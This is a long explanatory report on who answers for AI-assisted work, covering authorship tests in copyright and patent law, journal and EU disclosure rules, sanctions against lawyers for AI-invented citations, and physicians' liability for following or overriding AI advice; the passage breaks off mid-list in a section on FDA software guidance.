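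The USPTO's earlier guidance, from February 2024, assessed the person's contribution using the Pannu factors, which come from a 1998 case. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), these factors require an inventor to contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or putting it into practice. The contribution must not be insignificant in quality compared with the whole invention, and the inventor must do more than explain what is already well known.

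In November 2025 the USPTO withdrew all of that guidance. It now applies the Pannu factors only to decide which of several people are joint inventors. An AI is not a person and cannot be a joint inventor, so the factors don't apply when one person works with an AI. The USPTO likens AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases. An inventor may even use ideas that an AI generates, because inventors have always been free to use the ideas and help of others. The test is whether the person conceived the invention, and the AI's contribution no longer has to be weighed against theirs.

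Suppose a chemist asks an AI for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and it returns a complete structure that works. She can describe the molecule in full once she has read and understood the answer, but the guidance does not make clear whether she has conceived it or merely learned about it. The guidance is clearer about plant patents, where an inventor must have contributed to creating the plant and also appreciated that it was unique. The USPTO also presumes that the inventors named on an application are the real ones, so examiners may seldom need to decide such questions.

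Conception has some appeal as a test for reviewers because it requires them to fully understand what they put their name to, but they can understand a claim without checking it. A commander in Birmingham could have described the West Ham match exactly as the report did without knowing the match was fictitious.

### The tests compared

These are the results for people who prompted an AI and then refined its output or chose from it, with patent law added for comparison.

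| Test | What it asks | Evidence it accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Copyright Office | Did a person determine sufficient expressive elements? | Human material visible in the output; creative edits and arrangement | Refused Allen's picture after 624 rounds of prompting |
| AG München | Do the person's creative elements dominate the output? | Prompts containing specific creative choices | Refused all three logos, including the one with repeated corrections |
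| Beijing Internet Court | Did the person make an original intellectual contribution? | Original prompts, settings and records of changes | Protected Li's portrait; refused Zhou's pendant |
| Zhangjiagang court | Did the person make an original intellectual contribution? | Records of the process, showing choices and modifications | Refused Feng's chairs |
| Japan Copyright Office | Did the person use the AI as a tool, with creative intention and contribution? | Specific instructions, corrections between attempts, later edits | No court ruling; Chiba police treated a picture made with 20,000 prompts as protected |
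| UK section 9(3) | Who made the necessary arrangements? | Proof of who arranged for the work's creation | Usually the prompter, but no case has settled it |
| USPTO | Did a person conceive the complete invention? | A detailed description of the invention | Unclear where the AI supplied the whole solution |

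## The case for tying accountability to authorship

All of these tests except the British rule on necessary arrangements separate what a person determined from what the machine filled in. One view of accountability is that people should likewise answer only for the parts of a decision they determined.

Suppose an official has forty seconds to approve each of several hundred AI recommendations a day. It would be unfair to treat her as if she had reached each conclusion herself while nobody questions the manager who set the quota and picked the software. If accountability follows contribution, an investigator has to look at the manager too. This rule also gives people a reason to take care over the things they can change, while punishing them for anything else mostly teaches them to avoid the job.

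Courts and copyright offices also have practical experience of assessing a person's part in AI-assisted work. A Beijing court had a claimant change his settings during the trial to see how this affected the picture, and the U.S. Copyright Office watched a video of an artist at work. A disciplinary panel could similarly examine the drafts and search history behind a police report. Records made at the time would be useful even against officers who wanted to play down their part.

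### Causation in copyright and in tort

In *Causing Copyright*, Balganesh (2017) makes a legal argument that supports the comparison with liability. He was writing about American law before the current generation of AI. He starts with David Slater, a wildlife photographer who put his camera on a tripod in Indonesia, set it to autofocus and moved away, hoping that macaques would approach. One pressed the buttons and photographed itself. The U.S. Copyright Office then clarified its rules to say that a photograph taken by a monkey has no human author. Balganesh treats this as a ruling about causation. Slater had done a lot to bring the picture about, but the Office did not regard him as its cause because he did not press the shutter himself.

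Courts seldom discuss causation so openly in copyright cases. They usually look for originality in the finished work and presume that a person made it. Balganesh proposes that, when authorship is disputed, the claimant should have to prove both "creation in fact" and "legal creation." Creation in fact means that the claimant's actions contributed to the work. Legal creation means that the contribution was significant enough to deserve authorship, given the purpose of copyright.

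He takes this structure from negligence, a branch of tort, the law of civil wrongs. A court first decides whether the defendant's conduct was in fact a cause of the harm. It then decides whether the conduct was a "proximate" cause, which is largely a judgement about whether liability would serve the purposes of tort law, such as compensating victims and deterring carelessness.

The second step is necessary because a chain of causes has no natural end. *Thirty Six Views of Copyright Authorship by Jackson Pollock*, which also compares copyright with tort, remarks that the causes of a work go back to the Big Bang. Somebody has to choose which cause matters, and Balganesh argues that the reason for asking guides the choice. Detectives in a murder case can't stop at finding that poison killed the victim, because their purpose is to find the poisoner.

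In Birmingham, the staff member's search, the commander's drafting and the senior officers' approval all contributed to the report. An investigator would use the same evidence of these contributions to determine who wrote the report and who should answer for it. But copyright law attributes works to authors and tort law assigns liability for harm, so their thresholds for which contributions count may differ. For example, a person who changes one digit in a dosage table could cause a patient's death without becoming the table's author.

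Balganesh's account therefore supports borrowing copyright's methods of investigation, but not its threshold. He borrows from tort law for copyright and doesn't suggest using copyright to decide liability. He expects his proposal to change the outcome of few copyright cases.

Some of the older cases he collects are nineteenth-century disputes between someone who had planned a work and the people hired to carry it out. Courts usually treated the planner as the author, even if others had done much of the writing. They refused when the planner's connection with the finished work was too remote, for example when the planner had only suggested the subject. Applied to decisions, this approach would treat a senior officer who designed a report as its author, even if a junior or an AI drafted it.

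### Cao's test: whose reasons shaped the result

Cao is more specific about which contributions should count, describing authorship as a position of "giving and asking for reasons". It is fair to expect an author to defend a work only if the author's reasons affected it.

This is why Cao refuses to count clicks and prompts. When someone asks an image generator for a cat in boots, the system's default style determines nearly everything else about the picture, and regenerating the image many times does not change that. If the system also learns what the user tends to accept, it will offer more of the same, and the user may keep clicking while exercising less and less judgement. A log of a reviewer's approvals is weak evidence for the same reason, because it records the reviewer's activity but not their thinking.

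The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons. Cao's alternative, "dynamic-reflexive tracking", adapts it to people who find out what they want while they are working. Cao sets four conditions, all written with artists in mind. We can see how well they transfer by comparing a songwriter who composes with an AI and a housing officer whose AI recommends which applicants should get a council flat.

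Cao's condition of *diachronic reason formation* requires that a person's reasons can develop during the work. The songwriter might begin a song about a divorce, hear an unexpected melody from the AI and realise that she is writing about her mother. The housing officer might be inclined to refuse a man who gave up his last flat voluntarily, until she finds a letter in the file showing that his landlord had threatened him. Her view of the case should then change. The songwriter is also free to change her mind about what makes a good song, but the officer should not revise the eligibility rules between applicants.

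*Reflective uptake* means that the person evaluates these changes and accepts or rejects them, rather than drifting towards whatever the system supplies. Cao allows for judgements that people cannot put into words. The songwriter may only be able to say that something is wrong with a verse, and that is enough if what she rejects and revises consistently reflects that judgement. This standard would be too lenient for the officer because, although a hunch is a good reason to reopen a file, a man who has been refused a flat needs a reason he can dispute.

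*Trajectory efficacy* requires the person's reasons to make a practical difference to what happens next. Cao includes this because people can easily invent reasons afterwards. If the songwriter says she cares about plain language but keeps every ornate line the AI writes, her principle evidently had no effect on the song.

This condition is harder to apply to the officer. When the AI's recommendation is right, a careful officer and a careless one will both approve it unchanged. They differ in what they would have done if it had been wrong. Cao suggests that researchers compare people's own accounts with their revision histories and with what they rejected. For the officer, that would mean looking at how she handled many other applications, since a single approval reveals very little.

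Finally, *contestability and redirection* requires that the person can reject an output, that the rejection affects what the system does next, and that the person can take the work in a direction the system never offered. A songwriter who keeps asking for no chorus and keeps getting one lacks this power, as does a housing officer whose screen offers only "approve" and "refuse" when the sensible course is to ask for a doctor's letter. The officer probably didn't choose that screen, so if this condition fails, the investigator should find out who chose it.

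Cao also keeps a minimal version of the tracing condition, which requires an identifiable person who understands what the AI did in the task and can answer for the key choices. The officer would need to know, for instance, whether the AI had read the whole file or only the application form.

Cao proposes these conditions as a standard for creative authorship, not a rule of liability. For Cao, the purpose of control in creative work is to preserve the creator's agency and claim to the work, rather than to ensure safety or accountability. Cao also says the conditions are not sufficient for authorship.

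Creators can ask themselves a set of questions adapted from the ones investors ask company founders, but Cao warns against using it as a strict test. An articulate person may explain choices well without having controlled them, and someone who did control them may struggle to explain them. This would be a serious problem at a disciplinary hearing, where an articulate officer could lose their job and so has a strong reason to prepare a good story.

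### Two rules that already connect them

Medical journals already treat accountability as part of authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations on who may be named as the author of a research paper. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these criteria:

- a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data
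- drafting the paper, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content
- final approval of the version to be published
- agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part are properly investigated and resolved

People who meet only some of these criteria belong in the acknowledgements. Chatbots cannot be authors at all, because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. In January 2026, ICMJE added a section called *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* to its recommendations (ICMJE, 2026). It makes humans ultimately responsible for the accuracy of anything they produce with an AI's help, and tells them to disclose which tool they used and why.

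Authors become accountable by contributing to a paper, but their accountability extends well beyond what they contributed. A statistician who never entered the laboratory still agrees to make sure that questions about the laboratory work are answered. She doesn't take the blame for a colleague's fraud, but she can't dismiss it as somebody else's part of the paper. This approach would suit the Birmingham report better than the U.S. Copyright Office's practice of dividing a work into parts, because a commander who had helped write the report could not disclaim accountability for its mention of the match that never happened.

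Two features of the criteria suit journals better than police forces. A researcher can refuse to be accountable and be thanked in the acknowledgements instead, but a commander should not have that option. General supervision of a research group is also not enough for authorship. If the same rule applied to decisions, a chief constable who had only supervised the people writing the report would not be accountable.

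The European Union's AI Act connects accountability and authorship more loosely, through a labelling rule. Under Article 50(4), organisations and professionals that use AI to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if the text is published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation "holds editorial responsibility" for publishing it, according to the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 50*. The July 2026 amendments to the Act did not change this paragraph. It has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

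Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval do not count. If an AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies. The publisher should also make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

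The European Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July, before all the translations were ready. The web page where it publishes them, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted.

In the Commission's examples, a civil protection agency does not have to label AI-generated safety warnings if a public official approves them before release and the agency takes responsibility for them. But a website must label articles that one AI writes and another edits if the human editor checks only the grammar.

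Neither part of the exemption requires a person to have written the text. If an editor carefully checks an AI-written article and publishes it unchanged, the article needs no label, although it would have no author under the U.S. Copyright Office's test. The reviewer and the responsible party can also be different, as when a journalist checks an article and the newspaper company answers for it. Article 50(4) therefore only weakly supports tying accountability to contribution. The exemption depends on careful checking and a willingness to take responsibility, whoever shaped the text, and it does not establish who is liable if the article is wrong.

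### Writing the text and making the decision

The most obvious objection to using authorship as a test is that a person can choose every word of a document without making any of the judgements in it. The housing officer might accept an AI's recommendation to refuse an applicant, and a human assistant might then completely rewrite the AI's letter. Copyright law would treat the assistant as the author of the new wording, but the assistant had no say in the refusal. Another officer might study a file for two hours, decide to approve the application, and have the AI write the letter. The decision would be entirely hers, even though she might have no copyright in the letter.

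Copyright law is meant to protect expression and not ideas, and "refuse this application" is an idea. Applying a copyright test literally to decisions would therefore measure the wrong thing. The ICMJE criteria partly avoid this mistake, because writing assistance, language editing and proofreading do not make someone an author on their own. Cao also avoids it by distinguishing between handing over the execution of a work and handing over the judgement behind it, and is concerned only about the loss of judgement.

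Authorship tests also tend to depend on individuality. Cao asks creators whether another person who entered a similar prompt would get almost the same work. The Beijing Internet Court protected Li's portrait partly because it thought other users would have produced different ones. But two competent housing officers with the same file ought to reach the same decision, and neither is less accountable because the other would have agreed.

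Wording still matters. Someone who tidies a police report and changes "may pose a risk" to "poses a serious risk" has altered the judgement, perhaps without noticing.

A test aimed at the decision would have to divide it into different parts. An investigator would need to know who framed the question and the available options, who established the facts, and who chose the criteria and their weights. For each part, the investigator would also need to establish whether a person settled the matter or accepted what the AI supplied, whether a different answer would have changed the outcome, and whether the person had the authority and time to act on that answer. The housing officer who studied the file passes this test easily, even though the AI wrote her letter. The assistant no longer qualifies, unless the rewriting changed the grounds for refusal.

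In Birmingham, accountability would depend mainly on whether the force would still have recommended the ban without the match against West Ham. If so, whoever let the match into the report should answer for misleading the safety advisory group, but not for the ban. The chief inspector's findings leave it unclear how much the match mattered. Some critics go further and deny that anyone can separate the human and machine contributions to such a decision.

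Even with good evidence, someone who signs a decision without reading it seems to have almost nothing to answer for under a test based on contribution, because she determined almost nothing. The best reply is that she decided not to read it, and responsibility for a bad approval can go back to that choice, just as responsibility for a crash can go back to a driver's decision to drink. This seems right if she had the time and information to check properly. If she had neither, she would be excused under the contribution view and responsibility would shift to whoever put her in that position, which also seems right.

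But the reply depends on her duty to check the document, not on her contribution to it. Her colleague at the next desk did not read it either, and nobody would blame him, because checking it was not his job. Copyright law has no rule to distinguish them, since nobody has a duty to write a novel or paint a picture.

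## Lawyers answer for whatever they sign

Lawyers have the kind of duty that copyright law doesn't impose. A lawyer who signs a court document vouches for it, and if it cites a case that doesn't exist, she can't excuse herself by blaming a junior colleague or a chatbot. On this view, accountability comes with a role, and the signature shows who took on that role for a particular document, so nobody has to work out how much of it the lawyer wrote.

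### What a signature certifies

In US federal trial courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. At least one lawyer must sign every pleading and written motion, and people without a lawyer sign their own. Whoever presents the document certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", it has no improper purpose such as harassment, its factual claims and denials have a proper basis, and its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a "nonfrivolous" argument for changing it.

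Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, traces the practice of signing to English courts in the time of Sir Thomas More, when a signature showed only that a lawyer had examined the document's form. By 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court was treating it as a statement that the lawyer "personally has applied his own judgment". The signer's duty is non-delegable, so she remains answerable for it even when someone or something else does the work.

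The signer is not automatically at fault, however. The committee that revised Rule 11 in 1983 told judges to avoid hindsight and ask what it was reasonable to believe at the time. Judges may consider how long the signer had to investigate, whether she had to rely on her client for the facts, and whether she depended on another lawyer. Whoever signs must therefore explain the document, but her liability depends on how well she checked it. She must at least read it. The rule once said so explicitly, but the committee dropped the statement in 1993 because it thought the point was obvious.

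A judge who finds a violation can fine the signer, strike out claims or make the signer pay the other side's legal fees, but must not go further than deterrence requires. If the other side seeks sanctions, the signer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the document. The current rule also makes the signer's firm jointly responsible unless there are "exceptional circumstances". In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an older version of the rule allowed sanctions against the lawyer who signed but not against the firm.

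### How much checking the American Bar Association expects

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national association of US lawyers, addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. The opinion interprets the ABA's model rules of conduct and does not bind courts. To be competent under it, lawyers must reasonably understand what a tool can do and where it fails, but they need not be AI experts. Managers must set clear policies on using AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that staff follow them.

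Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the task. If she wants an AI to summarise hundreds of contracts, and has checked its summaries of a sample and found them accurate, she may not have to read the rest. Tools designed for legal work may also need less checking, especially if she has good experience of them. But before submitting anything to a court, she must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including misleading arguments and failures to cite authorities that count against her client.

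In *Farris*, decided in April 2026, the Sixth Circuit appeals court warned that even tools from trusted legal technology providers carry a risk of errors, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The lawyer in the case had used CoCounsel, a research assistant sold to law firms by the owner of Westlaw.

### Who paid for the invented cases

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) as the first high-profile instance of a lawyer citing cases invented by an AI. Steven Schwartz, who represented an injured passenger suing the airline, used ChatGPT for research and drafted a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist. He was not admitted to that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, but LoDuca did not read the cases. When the airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, Schwartz and LoDuca stood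 by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

Judge Kevin Castel fined the two men and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such rulings, attributes the penalty partly to the lawyers' decision to "double down". Federal courts in New York require bad faith before a judge can impose Rule 11 sanctions on his own initiative, so LoDuca might have escaped a fine if he had promptly admitted that he never checked.

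The leading English case is *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025), in which a pupil barrister cited five non-existent cases in her argument for a homeless client. She denied using AI. The High Court concluded that she had either invented the cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it. It found her conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but did not start them, partly because she was so junior and questions about her training and supervision remained unanswered. It referred her and the solicitor who had instructed her to their regulators.

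The same judgment dealt with a solicitor who had submitted his client's legal research to the court. Eighteen of its 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. He had not known this, so he was not in contempt, but the court referred him to his regulator too. It held that lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research must check it as they would check a trainee's work. It also warned heads of chambers and managing partners that in future cases it would ask what they had done to prevent the problem.

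The Alabama case *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) shows most clearly how courts treat the colleagues of a lawyer who misuses AI. Matthew Reeves, a lawyer at the firm Butler Snow, added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them. William Cranford signed and filed the motions. William Lunsford, who led the team and whose name appeared in the signature block, had not checked the citations either. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to send her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases. She did not sanction two colleagues who had no part in the citations, or the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI beforehand and had the citations in its other cases audited afterwards.

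The motions concerned the exchange of evidence, which Rule 11 does not cover, so Manasco relied on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers. She still treated the three men much as they would be treated under a strict reading of Rule 11. Reeves had supplied every false citation, but she gave Cranford and Lunsford the same punishment.

A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient in November 2026. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities, but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. The third was local counsel, the lawyer admitted in that court through whom outside lawyers file. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The judge still found that he had broken the rules, and Richmond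 points out that Rule 11 has no exception for local counsel.

Firms with good policies have sometimes avoided sanctions as well. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed quotations that did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, so the court made him pay $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm.

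Several rulings in 2026 depended on what lawyers did after someone noticed the mistake. *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (Coale, 2026) describes *Fletcher v. Experian*, in which the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for invented citations and evasive answers about them. The court said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. According to Vaquill, they too might have fared better if their motion to correct the brief had disclosed the AI use and apologised. The size of a penalty is therefore a poor guide to how badly a lawyer checked the work, because it also reflects how honestly they admitted the mistake.

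*State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026, may be the most useful ruling for the signature view. A lawyer's brief in a criminal appeal cited two fictitious cases. She admitted that she hadn't checked enough but said that nobody had used generative AI to write that part, and she couldn't explain where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) notes that the court never established their origin. The court didn't need to, because lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI, and it referred her for possible discipline. A copyright examiner who knew so little about how someone made a picture could hardly have decided who its author was.

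The court also removed the two citations and the arguments that went with them. Her client lost those arguments although he had signed nothing.

### When the signer is a judge

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders containing errors that turned out to involve AI. An opinion by Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey in a securities case misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and attributed invented quotations to them. An order by Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi blocking a state law on diversity programmes named people who weren't parties to the case and misquoted the law.

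In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting. Both said staff had released a draft before the usual review. Wingate had earlier called the mistakes clerical and declined to explain them further.

The consequences of signing a faulty document depend heavily on the signer's office. Neither judge paid a fine, because Rule 11 applies to lawyers and parties, and judges are immune from damages suits over their rulings. There are good reasons for this immunity, since judges who feared lawsuits might favour whichever side was readier to sue. The judges were still accountable in that they replaced or withdrew the orders, tightened their review procedures and, after a senator wrote to them, explained themselves. But an order can do more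 harm than a brief, because people have to obey it, and a lawyer who had let an intern's unchecked research into a filing could not have expected such mild treatment.

### Whether sanctions have reduced the errors

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started his database in April 2025 to find out how common the problem was. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He had logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and, by that date, 117 for the fourth.

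Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, and the longer record does not suggest that fines deter lawyers. Vaquill counted the American entries involving lawyers and found 4 for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to 12 October. By 2026, lawyers had been reading about *Mata* for three years. Manasco reasoned similarly in *Johnson v. Dunn* that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many cases for her to cite.

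That conclusion is premature. Many more lawyers used AI in 2026 than in 2023, and nobody knows how many filings they prepared with it, so the error rate may have fallen while the number of cases rose. There might also have been thousands more cases without the sanctions.

The database cannot settle the matter because it includes an error only if someone notices it, a court discusses it in writing and Charlotin finds the ruling. Opposing lawyers often notice the errors, but they are less likely to if they are relying on AI too. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge removed lawyers from a case after learning that both sides had used it. The latest quarters may also look low because Charlotin has yet to find all the rulings. In *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, he told Bloomberg Government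 that maintaining the database was "starting to feel a bit too much".

Not every entry involves a punished lawyer. In October, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved people representing themselves. Vaquill found that only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries were marked as leading to a professional sanction, and some entries record just a warning. Charlotin also includes a few cases where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Other trackers use different criteria. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 suspected or confirmed British cases by October.

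Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves, and so have no licence to lose, could separate the effect of deterrence from that of better technology. Lawyers' errors should fall faster if professional discipline works, but if both groups improve at the same rate, the improvement is probably due to better tools.

Penalties are also growing, so older cases are a weak guide to what sanctions can do. The median penalty among the American lawyer entries with a dollar amount was $3,000, which a busy firm could treat as a cost of doing business. But courts increasingly make offenders pay the lawyers who uncovered the fakes. An Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500, and the total in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, was more than $110,000. The researcher Riana Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention.

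### Errors that are harder to check

Fewer fake cases may not mean fewer errors. The Fifth Circuit observed in *Fletcher* that the problem is now often false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). These take longer to find than a fake case, which anyone with a legal database can detect in a minute. A reader has to open the decision to find a false quotation, and may have to read all of it to find that it doesn't support the argument. A real case cited for the wrong point will pass an automated citation check and may survive a quick skim, as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains.

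The signature view is most convincing for errors that are easy to check. It is fair to hold a lawyer accountable for a citation she never looked up, because looking it up was easy and she was the last person who could stop it reaching the court. Accountability also gives her a reason to check, though whether such pressure makes people check better is a question for experiments. The same reasoning would apply to the fictitious match in the Birmingham police report, but the commander couldn't have looked up whether the supporters posed enough of a risk to justify keeping them out.

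Legal work involves many judgments of this kind. Suppose an AI drafts a brief with accurate citations but leaves out the client's best argument. To notice, the signer would have to think through the case herself, and then the AI would have saved her little except typing. If she signs after a quick read, she has not applied her own judgment as the Supreme Court expects, but nothing in the brief would reveal it. Courts would rarely sanction her under Rule 11 anyway, because it requires her arguments to be nonfrivolous but not necessarily good. Her client would probably have to sue her for negligence, and the court would compare her work with what a competent colleague would have done, as courts do with doctors.

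## Doctors are judged by the care a competent colleague would take

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to prove four things. The doctor must have owed her a duty of care, which usually follows from treating her. The doctor must have breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done in the same circumstances. The breach must have caused an injury, and the injury must be one that a court can compensate. A doctor who prescribes ten times the right dose owes no damages if the pharmacist catches the mistake in time.

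If a dose injures a patient, a court asks whether a competent colleague would have given it. The court asks this whether the doctor copied the dose from an AI or calculated it by hand, because the doctor's share in producing the decision is not one of the factors it considers. The AI matters only as part of the circumstances. A mistake can be easier to excuse if any colleague would also have believed the AI, or harder to excuse if the AI gave the doctor a warning. This standard is close to the view that reviewers should answer for how well they checked.

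Courts differ in how they determine what a competent colleague would do. In the United States, a lay jury usually decides after hearing experts hired by each side (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). German courts appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the matter. American law traditionally judged doctors by customary practice. Some states now ask what a reasonable doctor would do, so a jury can find that the custom itself was careless.

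### Following and overriding an AI

In 2019, the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen proposed an example that has since become standard. A woman has ovarian cancer, and her hospital's AI recommends a dose of chemotherapy. The AI may be right or wrong, and her doctor may follow or override its recommendation.

Two of the four combinations rarely lead to a claim. If the AI is right and the doctor follows it, the patient probably does well. If the AI is wrong and the doctor overrides it, the patient avoids the harm, though the law doesn't reward the doctor for catching the error.

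If a doctor follows an AI recommendation that is wrong, how she is judged depends a lot on what it recommended. If she gave the usual dose, she can say that nearly every colleague would have done the same. But if the AI recommended five times the usual dose, she departed from normal practice by following it, and she will need a better reason than the AI's recommendation.

The last possibility is that the AI is right but the doctor overrides it, and the patient suffers harm that its advice would have prevented. If the AI recommended an unusually high dose and the doctor gave the usual one, following custom has traditionally protected her. Her position is much worse if she chose the unusual dose when both her colleagues and the AI favoured the usual one.

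Price and his co-authors worried that the law therefore gives doctors a reason to ignore an AI whenever it recommends unusual care, even if that care would be better for the patient.

All this changes once consulting an AI becomes normal. A doctor who didn't consult one might then be in breach, because a competent colleague would have. Overriding correct advice would become harder to defend. Following wrong advice would become easier to defend, unless the error was obvious or doctors knew that the tool did badly with that type of patient. A standard based on custom could also protect a careless doctor who only glances at an AI's recommendation and clicks "accept", if most doctors do the same. A jury applying the reasonable-doctor standard could still find against her.

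### What the medical boards expect

American doctors also answer to the state boards that license them, which can discipline a doctor whether or not a patient sues. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards, adopted a statement on AI in April 2024, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. It makes the doctor "ultimately responsible" for using AI and accountable for any harm that results. Under the statement, boards should hold doctors to this more strictly when the risk is higher, and the risk generally grows as a tool's work comes closer to practising medicine.

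Under the statement, a doctor who follows an AI's recommendation should be ready to explain why. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be". A doctor who overrides the AI should record the reason, which should generally be that following the advice would not have met the standard of care. A medical board could therefore discipline a doctor who approved every recommendation without reading it, even if no patient was harmed and so no negligence case reached court.

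The FSMB accepts that some AI systems are too complex for anyone to explain step by step. It still expects the doctor to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the AI reached its output, and to say why following or ignoring that output met the standard of care. A doctor can reasonably meet the second demand because it concerns the patient in front of her, but her interpretation of the AI may be little better than a guess. For example, people who saw the wolf classifier give correct answers had no reason to suspect that it relied on the snow.

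The doctor remains responsible even if the hospital supplied the AI, as Payne (2024) points out in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*. In its statement, the medical board group does ask hospitals and insurers that select tools to train doctors in using them, share reports on how each tool performs, and review the tools regularly. But medical boards regulate only the people they license, so they cannot discipline a hospital that ignores these requests.

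The statement assumes that a doctor considers each recommendation, but with some newer systems, no doctor does. An FSMB workgroup is drafting recommendations for state boards on regulating AI, especially tools that do clinical work with little or no direct supervision by a doctor (FSMB, 2026).

### How responsibility passes from the maker to the doctor

The maker of a prescription drug or medical device has a duty to warn of its dangers. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most American states accept, the company can meet that duty by warning the doctor instead of each patient. The doctor is the "learned intermediary" who understands the warning, knows the patient and decides whether to use the product. If the warning was adequate, a patient injured by one of the risks it covered can't sue the company for failing to warn her. The company can still be liable if the warning was poor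 or the product was defective in some other way.

It is unclear how well this reasoning fits AI. Suppose a company tells hospitals that its scan-reading software tends to miss small bleeds in older patients. A radiologist who knows this can check those patients' scans more carefully, so it makes sense to treat her as the intermediary. She can do much less with a warning that the software is wrong about 4% of the time, because she doesn't know which scans it has misread. And if the warning reaches only the hospital's purchasing department, she is not a learned intermediary.

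Companies can also protect themselves by contract. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, decided by the Supreme Court of Alabama in 2023, Alicia Sampson sued HeartWise, a clinic and two doctors over the death of Joshua Sampson. He had visited the clinic, which screened people for heart abnormalities, in August 2015. The clinic used HeartWise's software, which labelled each test result normal or abnormal and produced a report for both the doctor and the patient. According to testimony reproduced by FindLaw, no independent doctor reviewed the data before the report went back to the clinic, because HeartWise left clinical judgement to the clinic's own doctor. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that HeartWise was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

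The case is weak evidence about modern AI, since the software worked from built-in protocols and may only have applied fixed rules, but there is little other evidence. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported on 23 November that experts knew of few established precedents. Tacconelli and colleagues found too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study how courts decide them. Most malpractice claims settle out of court, and the rest can take years. Lawyers advising doctors about AI are therefore mostly predicting what courts will do.

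### When the FDA leaves the checking to doctors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients. Depending on the risk, the maker may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some of this software out of the FDA's control. The current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and replaced a version only three weeks old. Under it, software escapes regulation as a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

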